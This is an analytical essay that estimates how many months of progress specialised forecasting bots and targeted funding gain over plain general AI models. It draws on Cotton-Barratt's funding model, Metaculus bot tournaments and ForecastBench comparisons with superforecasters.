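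His model treats every doubling of the total spent so far as equally likely to bring the solution, up to some limit. Let R be current annual spending, and let p be the chance of success by the time total spending has grown by a factor of m. With spending growing steadily, the expected gain from an extra dollar is roughly

p ÷ (R × ln m) years.

Cotton-Barratt multiplies this by the yearly benefit of a solution. For nuclear fusion, he assumes annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. Under these assumptions, each extra dollar returns about $22. He presents this as a first estimate and would want better numbers before anyone acted on it.

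For a field of 10 researchers that spends $3 million a year and has an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown tenfold, the formula gives a cost of about $1.2 million per expected month gained. The earlier discounts for duplicated work and crowding out raise this to $4.6 million. A similarly small addition costs about $1 million per month gained when 24 months of work are known to remain. The uncertain problem is more expensive partly because the effort may fail. The field also keeps growing in the meantime, so today's money replaces a smaller share of the spending at the end.

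Errors about difficulty change the price relatively little, because difficulty enters only through a logarithm. If a 50% chance of success requires a hundredfold increase in spending instead of a tenfold one, the price only doubles. By contrast, a tenfold error in the size of the field changes the price tenfold.

The formula also assumes that nobody else changes their spending in response. Cotton-Barratt expects this to be nearly true in the very short term. Later, the extra work may draw others in or, in the long run, push them out. If the work draws people in, c is negative. Ten new researchers who attract five more would save the field of 10 up to 8.8 months, at $0.7 million per month saved. A good demonstration can therefore be very good value, because it can attract more researchers.

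Even when others leave, they usually do something useful elsewhere. In the original example with a field of 10, the five displaced researchers work elsewhere for the whole period, and the rest are free 4.4 months early. If the funder's hires also stop when the tool is finished, total spending on the tool rises by only about $1.3 million, or $0.3 million per month gained. Cotton-Barratt includes these freed resources in his model but would count them at a discount, perhaps 80 cents on the dollar, since other people's projects may be less valuable. A funder who cares only about this one tool should count them at zero.

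### Adding washout

The formulas above give the size of a lead when the work is done. Users may need it later. If a lead of D points halves every h months while the default path rises by g points a month, then after t months the lead is worth

(D ÷ g) × (1/2)^(t/h) months.

In the earlier example, a tool is 6 points ahead of models that gain a point a month. If that lead has a half-life of six months, it falls to 3 points after half a year and 1.5 after a year, so someone who first needs the tool a year after launch gains 1.5 months. Someone who uses it throughout that year has an average lead of about 3.2 months. At the same rate, the nine months that Metaculus attributed to good scaffolding would shrink to a little over two months after a year.

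The value of the lead depends heavily on the half-life. After a year, the 6-point lead would be worth only 0.4 months if the half-life were three months, but 3 months if it were twelve. Very fast AI progress would probably both shorten the half-life and raise g.

This sum assumes that the developers keep moving the tool to newer models. If they don't, the tool loses its whole lead in six months. Any fixed level of ability becomes common quickly. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A funder who wants to keep the whole 6 points has to pay for new work worth 3 points every six months.

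If the head start in the original example wears off at the same rate, then after a year the field of 10 is 1.1 months ahead, at a cost of $5.4 million per month gained, and the field of 100 is about four days ahead.

### No tool before its feasibility date

The researcher formula has another fault, which is that it will bring a tool forward to any date, even one before the feasibility date, if the funder hires enough people. Let F be the number of months until the feasibility date. Then

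time gained = the smaller of the formula's result and T − F.

Suppose the tool would arrive in 24 months by default, and adequate models will not exist until month 21. The most time that effort can save is then 3 months. The formula predicts a gain of 4.4 months for the field of 10, but 1.4 of those months cannot be realized, so the cost per month gained rises from $1.4 million to $2 million. Six new researchers would have gained almost the full 3 months for $3.6 million. If users arrive a year after launch and the lead halves every six months, they gain only 0.75 months, and the ten-person project costs $8 million per month gained.

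A funder will rarely know F. If good enough models are equally likely to exist already or to arrive in month 22, the expected gain is the average of 4.4 and 2, or 3.2 months. It would make sense to start with work that is useful in both cases, such as collecting test questions, and to delay hiring the rest of the team until somebody has tried the task on a current model.

### Build now or wait

Waiting looks attractive because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

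The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when that score first becomes possible, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a second.

These are all costs of running a finished model, paid each time it answers a question. They leave out what the developer spent on training it, on failed experiments and on staff. They also leave out most of the cost of turning a model into a tool, which includes finding out what officials need, collecting data, testing the results and persuading people to rely on them.

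The case for waiting depends on how much of the budget goes to running models. The forecast that Alexander bought for $8 would cost about 60 cents a year later if its price fell at Roodman and Bye's rate. An institute that wanted a million such forecasts could save more than $7 million by waiting a year. But a development project that spends $6 million on staff and $1 million on running models would save only about $0.9 million. It might not save even that, because developers tend to move to the newest model instead of waiting for last year's to become cheap.

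The distinction becomes less clear as AI systems do more of the programming, because running models then becomes part of the cost of development. One reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that finished work also involves retries, checks and human approval, and that this total cost probably falls much more slowly. That seems right, at least while people still approve the results.

Cotton-Barratt's model shows how much damage it would do to confuse the two costs. He considers a lone funder who can either spend a dollar on research now or keep it for a year. The funder should go on spending until the total spent so far reaches

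a × B ÷ i,

where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, a reflects how tractable the problem is, and i is what the dollar gains by waiting. With a = 1/15 and interest of 3%, the total comes to about twice a year's benefit. But i should also include any fall in the cost of research. If research itself became 13 times cheaper every year, i would be about 12, and the funder should stop at roughly half a percent of a year's benefit. That would be an argument for doing almost nothing yet. If the cost of research fell by 30% a year, the right total would be about a seventh of a year's benefit.

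However, others keep building forecasting tools while a funder waits. Suppose that in a year the field has grown from 10 researchers to 20 and still has 12 months of work to do. Adding ten researchers, half of them crowded out, would then gain 1.3 months for $3 million, or $2.4 million per month gained, compared with $1.4 million for starting today. Waiting would lower the cost per month gained only if development became more than 40% cheaper during that year, and users would still gain only 1.3 months instead of the 4.4 they would gain from starting today.

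## Metaculus tournaments: what specialised forecasting bots gain over plain models

Since the summer of 2024, forecasting bots built by outsiders have competed in Metaculus's tournaments against a baseline of the plain bots described earlier. The results allow a rough estimate, in months, of how much specialised work adds to a general model.

### How a tournament works

The Spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus released 327 questions, one every two hours, day and night, and closed each after 90 minutes. It later cancelled 30. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. As on ForecastBench, all the questions were about future events.

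Metaculus entered 65 baseline bots. Each usually fetches a news summary from a search service called AskNews and passes it to a model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a yes and one that leads to a no. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the answers. The prompt has hardly changed since 2024, so differences between these bots come mostly from the models inside them.

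Outside makers entered another 111 bots and competed for $50,000. The winner was GreeneiBot2, which, according to its maker, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines several runs. An earlier winner, Panshul42, wrote one report on how often similar things had happened before and another on what was special about the current case, then made five forecasts with three different models.

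Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus combined the ten forecasts on each question into one and did the same for a team of ten leading bots. It chose the bots by their performance on the remaining questions, so that lucky guesses on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

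### Peer scores

Metaculus scores the entrants against one another. If a bot gave probability p to what actually happened, and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities the other entrants gave it, then

peer score = 100 × ln(p ÷ G).

Suppose one bot gives a 70% chance that a strike will end by Friday and all the others give 60%. If the strike ends, the bot earns 100 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.60), or about 15 points. If the strike goes on, the bot loses about 29 points, because it gave that outcome 30% and the others gave it 40%. Numeric questions use the same formula with probability densities. The head-to-head score between the bots and the professionals also uses this formula, with only two sides. A lead of 8 points is roughly equivalent to giving the true outcome 65% when a rival gives it 60%.

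Peer scores adjust for hard questions because every bot faces the same ones, but a bot's score drops when its rivals improve. Metaculus kept a baseline bot running on GPT-4o for a year, with only small changes to its prompt and news source. It finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. We therefore can't simply subtract one season's scores from another's to get a monthly rate of progress, which has to come from other data. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the programme, describes a separate leaderboard for which Metaculus runs the major models with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions.

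### Where the nine months come from

In the Fall 2025 tournament, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points a question. Metaculus estimates that plain frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the lead by the rate gives

5 ÷ 0.9 = 5.6 months and 11 ÷ 0.9 = 12.2 months,

and the middle of the range, 8 points, gives 8.9 months, hence "around nine months".

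The rate agrees with another figure in the same review. Metaculus puts GPT-5.1 about 16 points above GPT-4o, and OpenAI released the two models 18 months apart, which works out at about 0.9 points a month. Both figures come from the same leaderboard, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

Progress may be much more uneven than an average suggests. When Metaculus ranked its baseline bots against each other in Spring 2026, the one using o3, a model from April 2025, averaged 8.5 points. The one using GPT-5.2, released eight months later, averaged 8.6. At 0.9 points a month, the newer model should have been about 7 points ahead. Each score has a 95% interval about 7 points wide, so chance could explain much of the shortfall. But if progress had slowed to 0.45 points a month, the same scaffolding would be worth 18 months of model progress instead of nine, even though it had not improved.

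The baseline score also depends on the model's settings. The best baseline bot, which ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort turned up, scored 11.3, while the same model on its standard setting scored 4.6. At the usual rate of progress, that difference equals seven and a half months, nearly as much as the best outside teams gained from all their work in the autumn. Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the bot with more reasoning scored higher in every one. A developer can therefore show a larger lead over the plain model by leaving the plain model on its default setting.

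### Luck, error bars and older models

The top five in the autumn came from a field of 134, large enough for some bots to finish near the top by luck. The effect of luck can be estimated roughly from the intervals for the ten best bots in Spring 2026, which were about 8.5 points wide, implying a standard error of about 2.2. If 100 equally good bots had errors of that size, the best five would average about 4.4 points more than the field, which is close to the bottom of the range of 5 to 11. Real bots differ in skill, so luck contributes less than this, but it probably makes the estimate of nine months somewhat too high.

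Luck can't explain the whole lead, though. Six of the ten bots that Metaculus chose for its spring team also finished among the ten best bots on the 99 questions it had set aside for the professionals. By pure luck, fewer than one would have done so on average. None of the 65 baseline bots reached the top ten on either set of questions.

The error bars are a bigger obstacle to giving an exact number of months. If two bots' errors are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, or nearly seven months. Averaging over five winners reduces this uncertainty, but less than usual, because they all answered the same questions and an unlucky selection would affect them all.

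Differences between the underlying models can also be mistaken for the effect of scaffolding. This hardly affects the autumn estimate, because both sides ran GPT-5, although some makers mixed in other models. It affects the spring results much more, because outside makers could upgrade their models during the season while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered Metaculus's survey had used GPT-5.4, while the best Metaculus bot ran GPT-5.1.

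The spring results still allow a rough check. The top five bots averaged 17.7 points. The best baseline bot came 18th by total score, so it must have averaged less than 12.7. The lead was therefore at least 5 points, or five and a half months of model progress at 0.9 points a month. But the baseline bot's model, GPT-5.1, was five months old when the tournament ended, so newer models could account for as much as 4.5 points of that minimum lead. That is unlikely, since the baseline bots on GPT-5.2 did no better than the one on GPT-5.1, and bot makers had the newest model for only part of the season.

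Six months seems a safer working estimate of the lead than nine, and anything from three to twelve is compatible with the data. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that several people in the field thought nine months too low, though some may have had a forecasting system to sell. A different contest also suggests that the lead is real. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans, Metaculus's plain bot on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130. De Neufville, who works with the startup Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that Preseen came third.

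### Whether the lead is washing out

If washout were eroding the lead, plain bots should climb the rankings over time. They have fallen instead.

| Season | Best baseline bot | Position as share of the field | Bot team's score against the professionals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | 7% | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 | 14% | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 | 2% | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
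| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 | 2% | −20.03 (−28.63 to −11.41) |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | 10% | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | 10% | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) |

The best baseline bot fell from 2nd to 14th to 18th place, but the field was also growing. Relative to the size of the field, it did equally well in the last two seasons, so the apparent rise in the value of scaffolding all came between the middle and the end of 2025.

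Cost is part of the explanation. After the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash, both of Metaculus, concluded that scaffolding brought only marginal gains compared with the choice of model. But most entrants had avoided the strongest model, o1, because of its cost, so they couldn't say what good scaffolding on top of o1 would have achieved. Most entrants avoided o3 for the same reason in the next quarter. Metaculus's simple prompt was beating elaborate programs that ran on weaker models. By the autumn, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered its survey were using a frontier model, so the contest could better compare scaffolds on models of similar strength. The best scaffolds may have given a lead of several months over plain models all along.

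The other part is probably the shift, mentioned earlier, in how well models use their scaffolding. In the autumn, Metaculus entered a modified baseline bot that could search in several steps, using what it had already found to choose what to look up next. It finished 10th, four places above the best ordinary baseline bot, a small difference in a noisy ranking.

The results from this period count against the simple version of the washout argument, in which a better general model erases the advantage of specialised software. A weaker version may still be true, because the makers kept rebuilding their bots and switching to new models. Individual techniques seem to help only briefly. Among the autumn's prize winners, higher scores correlated with limiting how close forecasts could come to 0 or 100% (0.48) and with carefully calculating how often similar events happen (0.38). Metaculus' *What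 AI forecasting strategy works best*, its survey of the spring entrants, found correlations of −0.03 and 0.02 for the same two techniques.

The two surveys looked at different groups of bots, and the autumn correlations may have been due to chance. None of the 33 features in the spring survey had a statistically significant link to performance once Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Whether the techniques stopped working or never worked, bots built around them in the autumn had little advantage by spring.

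A cleaner test would keep one scaffold fixed for a year and run it with each new model as it came out. Without such a test, the half-life in the washout formula remains a guess. Alexander estimated a six-month lead in November 2026, compared with nine months a year earlier, but both numbers are too rough to show that the lead is shrinking.

### Catching up with the professionals

The bot team's gap to the professionals reflects progress in both models and scaffolding. From Q2 2025 to Spring 2026, the gap shrank by almost 19 points. Plain models improved by 0.9 points a month, which should account for about 8 of those points. The other 10 or so roughly match what good scaffolding added in the autumn, which would make sense if bot makers started using it with strong models during this period. This breakdown is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the gap's total reduction runs from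 about 9 to 28 points.

Easier questions don't explain why the gap narrowed. The spring tournament had fewer multiple-choice questions, which had been the bots' worst type, but applying the Q2 2025 scores to the spring's mix of question types would have narrowed the gap by only a little over one point. The professionals may also have changed, since they get practice as a team and use AI tools themselves.

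Wilson found that the gap of 0.26 points in Summer 2026 was not significantly smaller than the spring's. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring on the same kind of ranking. A combined forecast from all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. At the usual rate of improvement, this put the ten best bots about 13 months ahead of the full field, in which many bots may have run old or weak models.

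Alexander had expected the bots to take longer. In July 2026 he extended the trend of the plain models, added nine months for scaffolding, and estimated a score of 31 for the best AI systems against 36 for the top professionals, which implied parity in about six months. Combining bots may be one reason the teams were already level that summer. In the spring, the top bot alone trailed the professional team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. That improvement equals nearly three months of progress, and a user who can afford two good bots from different makers gets most of it without building anything.

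### What the bots cost

The makers of the ten best bots in the autumn tournament had spent from less than 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work on them. Among all survey respondents, hours and score were almost uncorrelated (0.08). But Metaculus noticed that most makers without prizes had spent very little time, and that everyone who reported 80 hours or more had won a prize. Competent engineering seems to help for the first few weeks and add little after that.

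In the spring the correlation rose to 0.32, but it was again not significant after correction for the number of tests. Metaculus had answers from only 48 of the 180 bots, and it required prize winners to respond, so makers who worked for months and failed are probably missing. Effort may well matter more than the autumn survey suggested, particularly now that makers can no longer improve their bots easily by switching to a better model.

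At the researcher cost assumed earlier, $300,000 a year, 40 hours of work costs about $6,000 and four months costs $100,000. If that work puts a bot six months ahead of plain models, its maker pays between $1,000 and $17,000 per month gained. In the model of a ten-person field, the cheapest project cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per month gained. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a bot's maker is paying for a private lead over plain models, while a funder wants to speed up the whole field.

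Running a good bot is also cheap. In the autumn, the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 a question and the bottom half about $0.50, or about $420 and $150 over a tournament of 300 questions. Winners typically called a model 28 times per question to research, forecast and criticise, while the others called one 7 times. In the spring, spending was only weakly linked to performance.

Some of the most valuable work on bots is routine, such as fixing bugs and recalibrating forecasts. One maker lost 80 points on a single question because his bot had confused its units. Averaged over 300 questions, that loss cancels more than a week of model progress. Recalibration means fitting a simple curve to a bot's past forecasts and using it to correct systematic over- or underconfidence. On yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, it improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016, which equals about a year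 of progress at the overall rate on ForecastBench, though the questions there are different. But in the spring, makers whose code pushed forecasts towards 0 or 100%, a common form of recalibration, tended to score lower, so a correction that helps one generation of bots may hurt the next.

Metaculus also tried a low-effort improvement, using an automated search to find a better prompt for GPT-4.1. The search judged candidate prompts by how closely their forecasts matched those of the site's human community. The new prompt beat the standard one in development, but in the live autumn tournament it averaged 2.8 points a question, compared with 4.7 for the standard prompt.

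### Training a model to forecast

Other teams train the model itself. They start with one whose weights are public, give it many questions with known outcomes, and reward accurate probabilities. This requires more data and computing than scaffolding does, and a newer model may still outperform the trained one.

The startup Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in this way. Metaculus reports that on its questions from Q2 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The test used past questions and the site's baseline score, which compares a forecast with even odds instead of with other entrants. On yes-or-no questions, a baseline point equals about 0.7 peer points, so if all the questions were yes-or-no, the gain over the untrained model would be 5 peer points, or five to six months. Mantic gained no time over Gemini 3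 Pro, which anyone could already rent.

The company Lightning Rod trained a smaller model, Foresight-32B. On past Metaculus questions that it had not seen in training, it had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, an open model about seven times its size. There is no measured rate of progress for those questions, so the difference can't be converted into months of progress. On live questions, Foresight-32B has taken first place in the sports section of ProphetArena, a public leaderboard.

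Researchers at a Max Planck institute trained another small model, OpenForecaster. According to Metaculus, both it and Foresight-32B moved towards the level of the previous generation of commercial models, but neither matched the best models of its time. Metaculus adds that some results in this area come from private tests on past questions. Such tests can overstate a model's forecasting ability if its training data covered the outcomes, and telling the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment cited by Metaculus, the Brier scores of models told to ignore what they knew differed by 52% from those of models without that knowledge.

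Teams outside the large AI developers can train only models whose weights they can get, so much of the gain goes into catching up with commercial models. They can't easily find out what the same training would do for a frontier model, while the large developers can do that training whenever they choose. A trained model can still make forecasts cheaper, and it can be useful in an ensemble because its mistakes differ from those of the other models. The best combination in Mantic's experiments included its trained model alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, though Mantic had not used that combination in live forecasting.

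### One team's lead and everyone's date

The best team's lead over its rivals is far smaller than its lead over a plain model. In Spring 2026, GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 points and the runner-up, Preseen's Atlas, averaged 18.3. The difference is worth about three weeks of progress, and the error bars are far too wide to tell the two apart. Without GreeneiBot2, the best available forecasts that spring would have been almost as good.

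*Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* takes the absence of a clear leader as evidence against scaffolding. It argues that building scaffolding is ordinary software engineering, so if it gave a large advantage, companies with teams of engineers should dominate the tournaments. Instead, seven of the ten best makers in the spring were hobbyists, including two of the top three. But 17 outside bots also finished above the best baseline bot, which suggests that scaffolding does help and that a capable amateur can build most of what a company can. This is discouraging for a funder, because the advantage exists but paying one more team to produce it adds very little.

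The tournaments themselves may have added more. Metaculus pays $175,000 a year in prizes, and dozens of hobbyists probably would not have built and tested forecasting bots without a contest to enter. The startups probably would have built theirs anyway, though they too use the results to find out what works and to impress customers. We can't say how many months of progress the contests gained, because nobody knows what either group would have done without them.

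A specialised bot also has to reach users before its lead can give them good forecasts sooner. Most hobbyists' bots only answer tournament questions, but some makers publish their code, and Metaculus offers a template bot that a newcomer can set up in under an hour. The best open-source entry in the spring, nostreambot, came 11th, seven places above the best baseline bot, and anyone may copy and change it. Its release probably did more than GreeneiBot2's victory to give other people good forecasts sooner, even though GreeneiBot2 was the better forecaster.

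## ForecastBench: whether specialist teams or large developers got there first

Large AI developers and small companies both compete on ForecastBench, so its results can show which kind of team first forecast as well as superforecasters. The forecasting company Cassi AI has the best claim to being first. But xAI, which makes the Grok models, tied with Cassi in the first results that included outside entries, and Cassi's lead since then seems to be a few months.

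### Questions, scores and leaderboards

The Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, conflict records and Wikipedia tables. One example, from Bastani and colleagues, is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction platforms. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

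The baseline leaderboard ranks plain models, which get no tools and no market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, and its market questions come with a price about ten days old. The institute also enters plain models in the tournament. New entries appear on the tournament leaderboard after 50 days, and until then a preliminary leaderboard ranks them on data questions only.

Superforecasters and the newest systems have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, writes the adjustment as

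adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market's price. If the market gave a bill a 90% chance of passing and it failed, the difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has a poor Brier score of 0.64, but did 0.17 better than the market. Data questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did.

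In March 2026 the institute began to rank entries by a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters then scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. The best systems had gained 2.4 points in a year, or 0.2 a month, so each point took about five months.

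### The projection and the result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish some AI systems from superforecasters. This was four months earlier than the November 2026 date projected in October 2025. The systems came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and the four-month gain may not be due to the teams that specialised in forecasting.

But July 2026 is well inside the projection's interval, which began in December 2025, and the size of the gain depends on which projection is used. By March 2026 the central date had slipped to March 2027. Switching to the Brier Index moved it to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Measured from those dates, the systems arrived eight or ten months early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the institute's survey on when AI would beat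 the benchmark. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2033, but measuring from the public's date would credit Cassi with an implausible gain of seven years.

The projection and the July announcement also concern different events. The projected date is when the trend reaches the superforecasters' score, but a system can be statistically indistinguishable from them while still scoring lower, if the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that the company's Foresight-v3 scored 67.7 on 6 July, against 69.3 for superforecasters, and was within their confidence interval. That gap corresponds to about eight months of progress.

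Even a precisely measured early arrival could be the result of general models improving faster than the trend. To credit the specialists, we would need to know when plain models reach the same level. Alexander expects this by the end of 2026, which would put the specialists five or six months ahead. That date would also be close to the October projection, as expected, since the projection was based on plain models. But the projection's interval is two years wide, so the agreement is weak evidence.

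### Who arrived when

xAI and Cassi both made forecasts in October 2025, and early in 2026 they shared second place behind superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, xAI gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question and its standard tools for searching the web and running code, had it forecast eight times, and averaged the answers. Cassi ran the much more elaborate pipeline described earlier, with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 inside it.

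| Date | Small teams | Large developers |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | Cassi and Lightning Rod make forecasts | xAI makes forecasts |
| March 2026 | | Four Google DeepMind systems pass superforecasters on data questions, but three soon slip back |
| Late June 2026 | Cassi passes superforecasters on market questions | |
| July 2026 | Cassi leads the AI systems; Torchcast has the top three places on the preliminary leaderboard | xAI and Google DeepMind are indistinguishable from superforecasters |

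Google DeepMind therefore seems to have got there first on data questions, and Cassi on market questions.

*AIA Forecaster* reported in November 2025 that a specialised system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. That would put the specialists well ahead, since the institute didn't report parity until eight months later. But the test used two rounds of questions whose outcomes were already known. Metaculus, in *AI forecasting in 2026*, doesn't accept such results as conclusive and wants to see the systems in live tournaments.

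xAI's early result weakens the case for funding specialists. If a general model with its ordinary tools and eight attempts can match a purpose-built pipeline, the default path to that level of accuracy was probably only slightly behind the specialists. Most specialists also depend on the large developers, whose models set their feasibility dates. Lightning Rod, which trains its own small model, is a partial exception. Its main advantage is that customers can run Foresight-v3 privately on a single graphics processor.

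However, the developers' behavior may not show what would have happened without any targeted effort. xAI might not have tested Grok on these questions if the institute hadn't built a public leaderboard, and competition for first place may have encouraged Google DeepMind to enter so many systems. A leaderboard entry also isn't a service that a ministry can use, so the developers may have built their systems as early as the specialists did and still be behind in getting them into use.

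### Cassi's lead in months

Comparing the top scores on the two leaderboards would give a badly misleading estimate, because only one gives models the market price. Dominus compared 30 pairs of the institute's own runs that differed only in whether the model was given the price. Having the price typically added about 16 index points on market questions. This raised the overall score by roughly 8 points, equivalent to more than three years of progress.

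The plain models on the tournament leaderboard are a fairer comparison, since they are also given the price. Murphy reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, on which Cassi's ensemble had 67.9, plain Gemini 3 Pro 67.8 and plain GPT-5 67.2. At 0.2 points a month, Cassi was three and a half months ahead of GPT-5, one of the two models in its ensemble, and two weeks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The release date of Gemini 3 Pro roughly fits this estimate, because Google released it in November 2025, a few weeks after Cassi's first forecasts. These estimates are imprecise, however. The gap between Cassi and GPT-5 is uncertain by about 1.4 points, or seven months, in either direction.

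Cassi's lead over GPT-5 also depends on how it uses the market price. Its last step compares the system's forecast with the price, and a model reviews the forecast if the two disagree strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this improves the Brier score by nearly 0.01, which is equivalent to about seven months of progress. Without this step, the ensemble would have scored about 66.5, lower than plain GPT-5 with the price in its prompt.

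The July results suggest that Cassi had a slightly larger lead over the other developers. The p-value is the probability that superforecasters would, by luck, come out at least as far ahead as they did if the system were exactly as accurate as they are. It was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for xAI and Google DeepMind. If the standard error of the gap with superforecasters was about one point, as the April margins of error imply, Cassi was about a quarter of a point behind them and the two developers were about one point behind. That puts Cassi about four months ahead of the two developers. Part of this lead may come from newer underlying models, since Cassi's leading entry dates from May.

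Murphy also tested one piece of scaffolding, a running summary, by itself. After each search, the program makes the model write down its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy ran the program on 400 past ForecastBench questions with and without this summary.

| Model | Index points added by the summary | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 15 |
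| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.4 | −2 |

The figures in months hold only if the leaderboard's rate of progress applies to this test. Even then, the same scaffolding technique gains more than a year with one model and nothing with another, so any single figure for the value of scaffolding averages very different cases.

On the same questions, Murphy's full system beat the forecasts Cassi had made in autumn 2025 by 2.4 points, equivalent to a year of progress. Evaluating the system on all 400 questions cost about $250. The comparison favors Murphy, who used a newer model and worked on questions whose outcomes were already known. A second model checked the search results shown to the system for leaked information and flagged 1.5% of them. Still, the experiment suggests that one academic with a good general model can quickly catch up with a specialist company, much as hobbyists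 do on Metaculus.

### The dispute over parity

Much of the dispute concerns the human score, which comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* complains that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure and didn't work in teams, where they do better. About eight people answered each question, whereas even a minimal order from a Good Judgment client gets 16 or more. AI systems may therefore have matched superforecasters working well below their best.

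The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had not published any results from it by early December. Until it does, the near-tie that Wilson reports on Metaculus is probably the best live evidence.

The age of the human forecasts doesn't necessarily favor AI. On market questions, the adjustment measures everyone against the market, so if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, the newer systems are held to a higher standard than the superforecasters were. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had an unusually easy or hard mix of questions, and found that correcting for this would change their score by only 0.0006.

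Index scores published in different months aren't directly comparable because of rescaling. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the index includes the average difficulty of all questions, which had risen. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that superforecasters were still far ahead.

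Good Judgment also objects that data questions suit machines, which can look up long records and calculate how often something has happened. Developers now know which data series the questions come from and can practise on them. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage here, so it treats Cassi's lead on market questions as more significant. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The human side of the market comparison also rests on only 57 resolved questions, which count for as much in the overall score as 521 data questions.

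With hundreds of entries, some system may pass the superforecasters by luck, as one superforecaster noted in the institute's survey. Early leads can also disappear quickly, as they did for the three Google DeepMind systems that slipped back in the spring. The 50-day wait removes some of the noise, but not the advantage of picking the best of many systems. If 20 equally good systems each had a standard error of half a point, the highest score would be about one point above their average, or five months of apparent progress. The real effect is probably smaller because the systems answer many of the same questions and so share much of their luck. It could still explain a good part of Cassi's four-month lead over xAI and Google DeepMind, but it is less likely to explain why Cassi was among the leaders in both the first results and the July ones.

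The objection about market prices is harder to answer. Murphy built a forecaster with no language model, which submits the market price on market questions and the historical frequency on data questions. It scored 69.9 on the autumn 2025 questions, and neither Cassi's system nor Grok did significantly better. A minimal method, an elaborate pipeline and a plain model may have finished so close together that autumn because none of them added much to what anyone could look up.

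*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026. Frontier models consistently added close to no information to the market price, and the amount did not increase as models grew. In the one round with public human forecasts, superforecasters added about ten times as much. Good Judgment points to a similar result from the *Financial Times*, which tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, and its explanations showed it had relied heavily on market prices.

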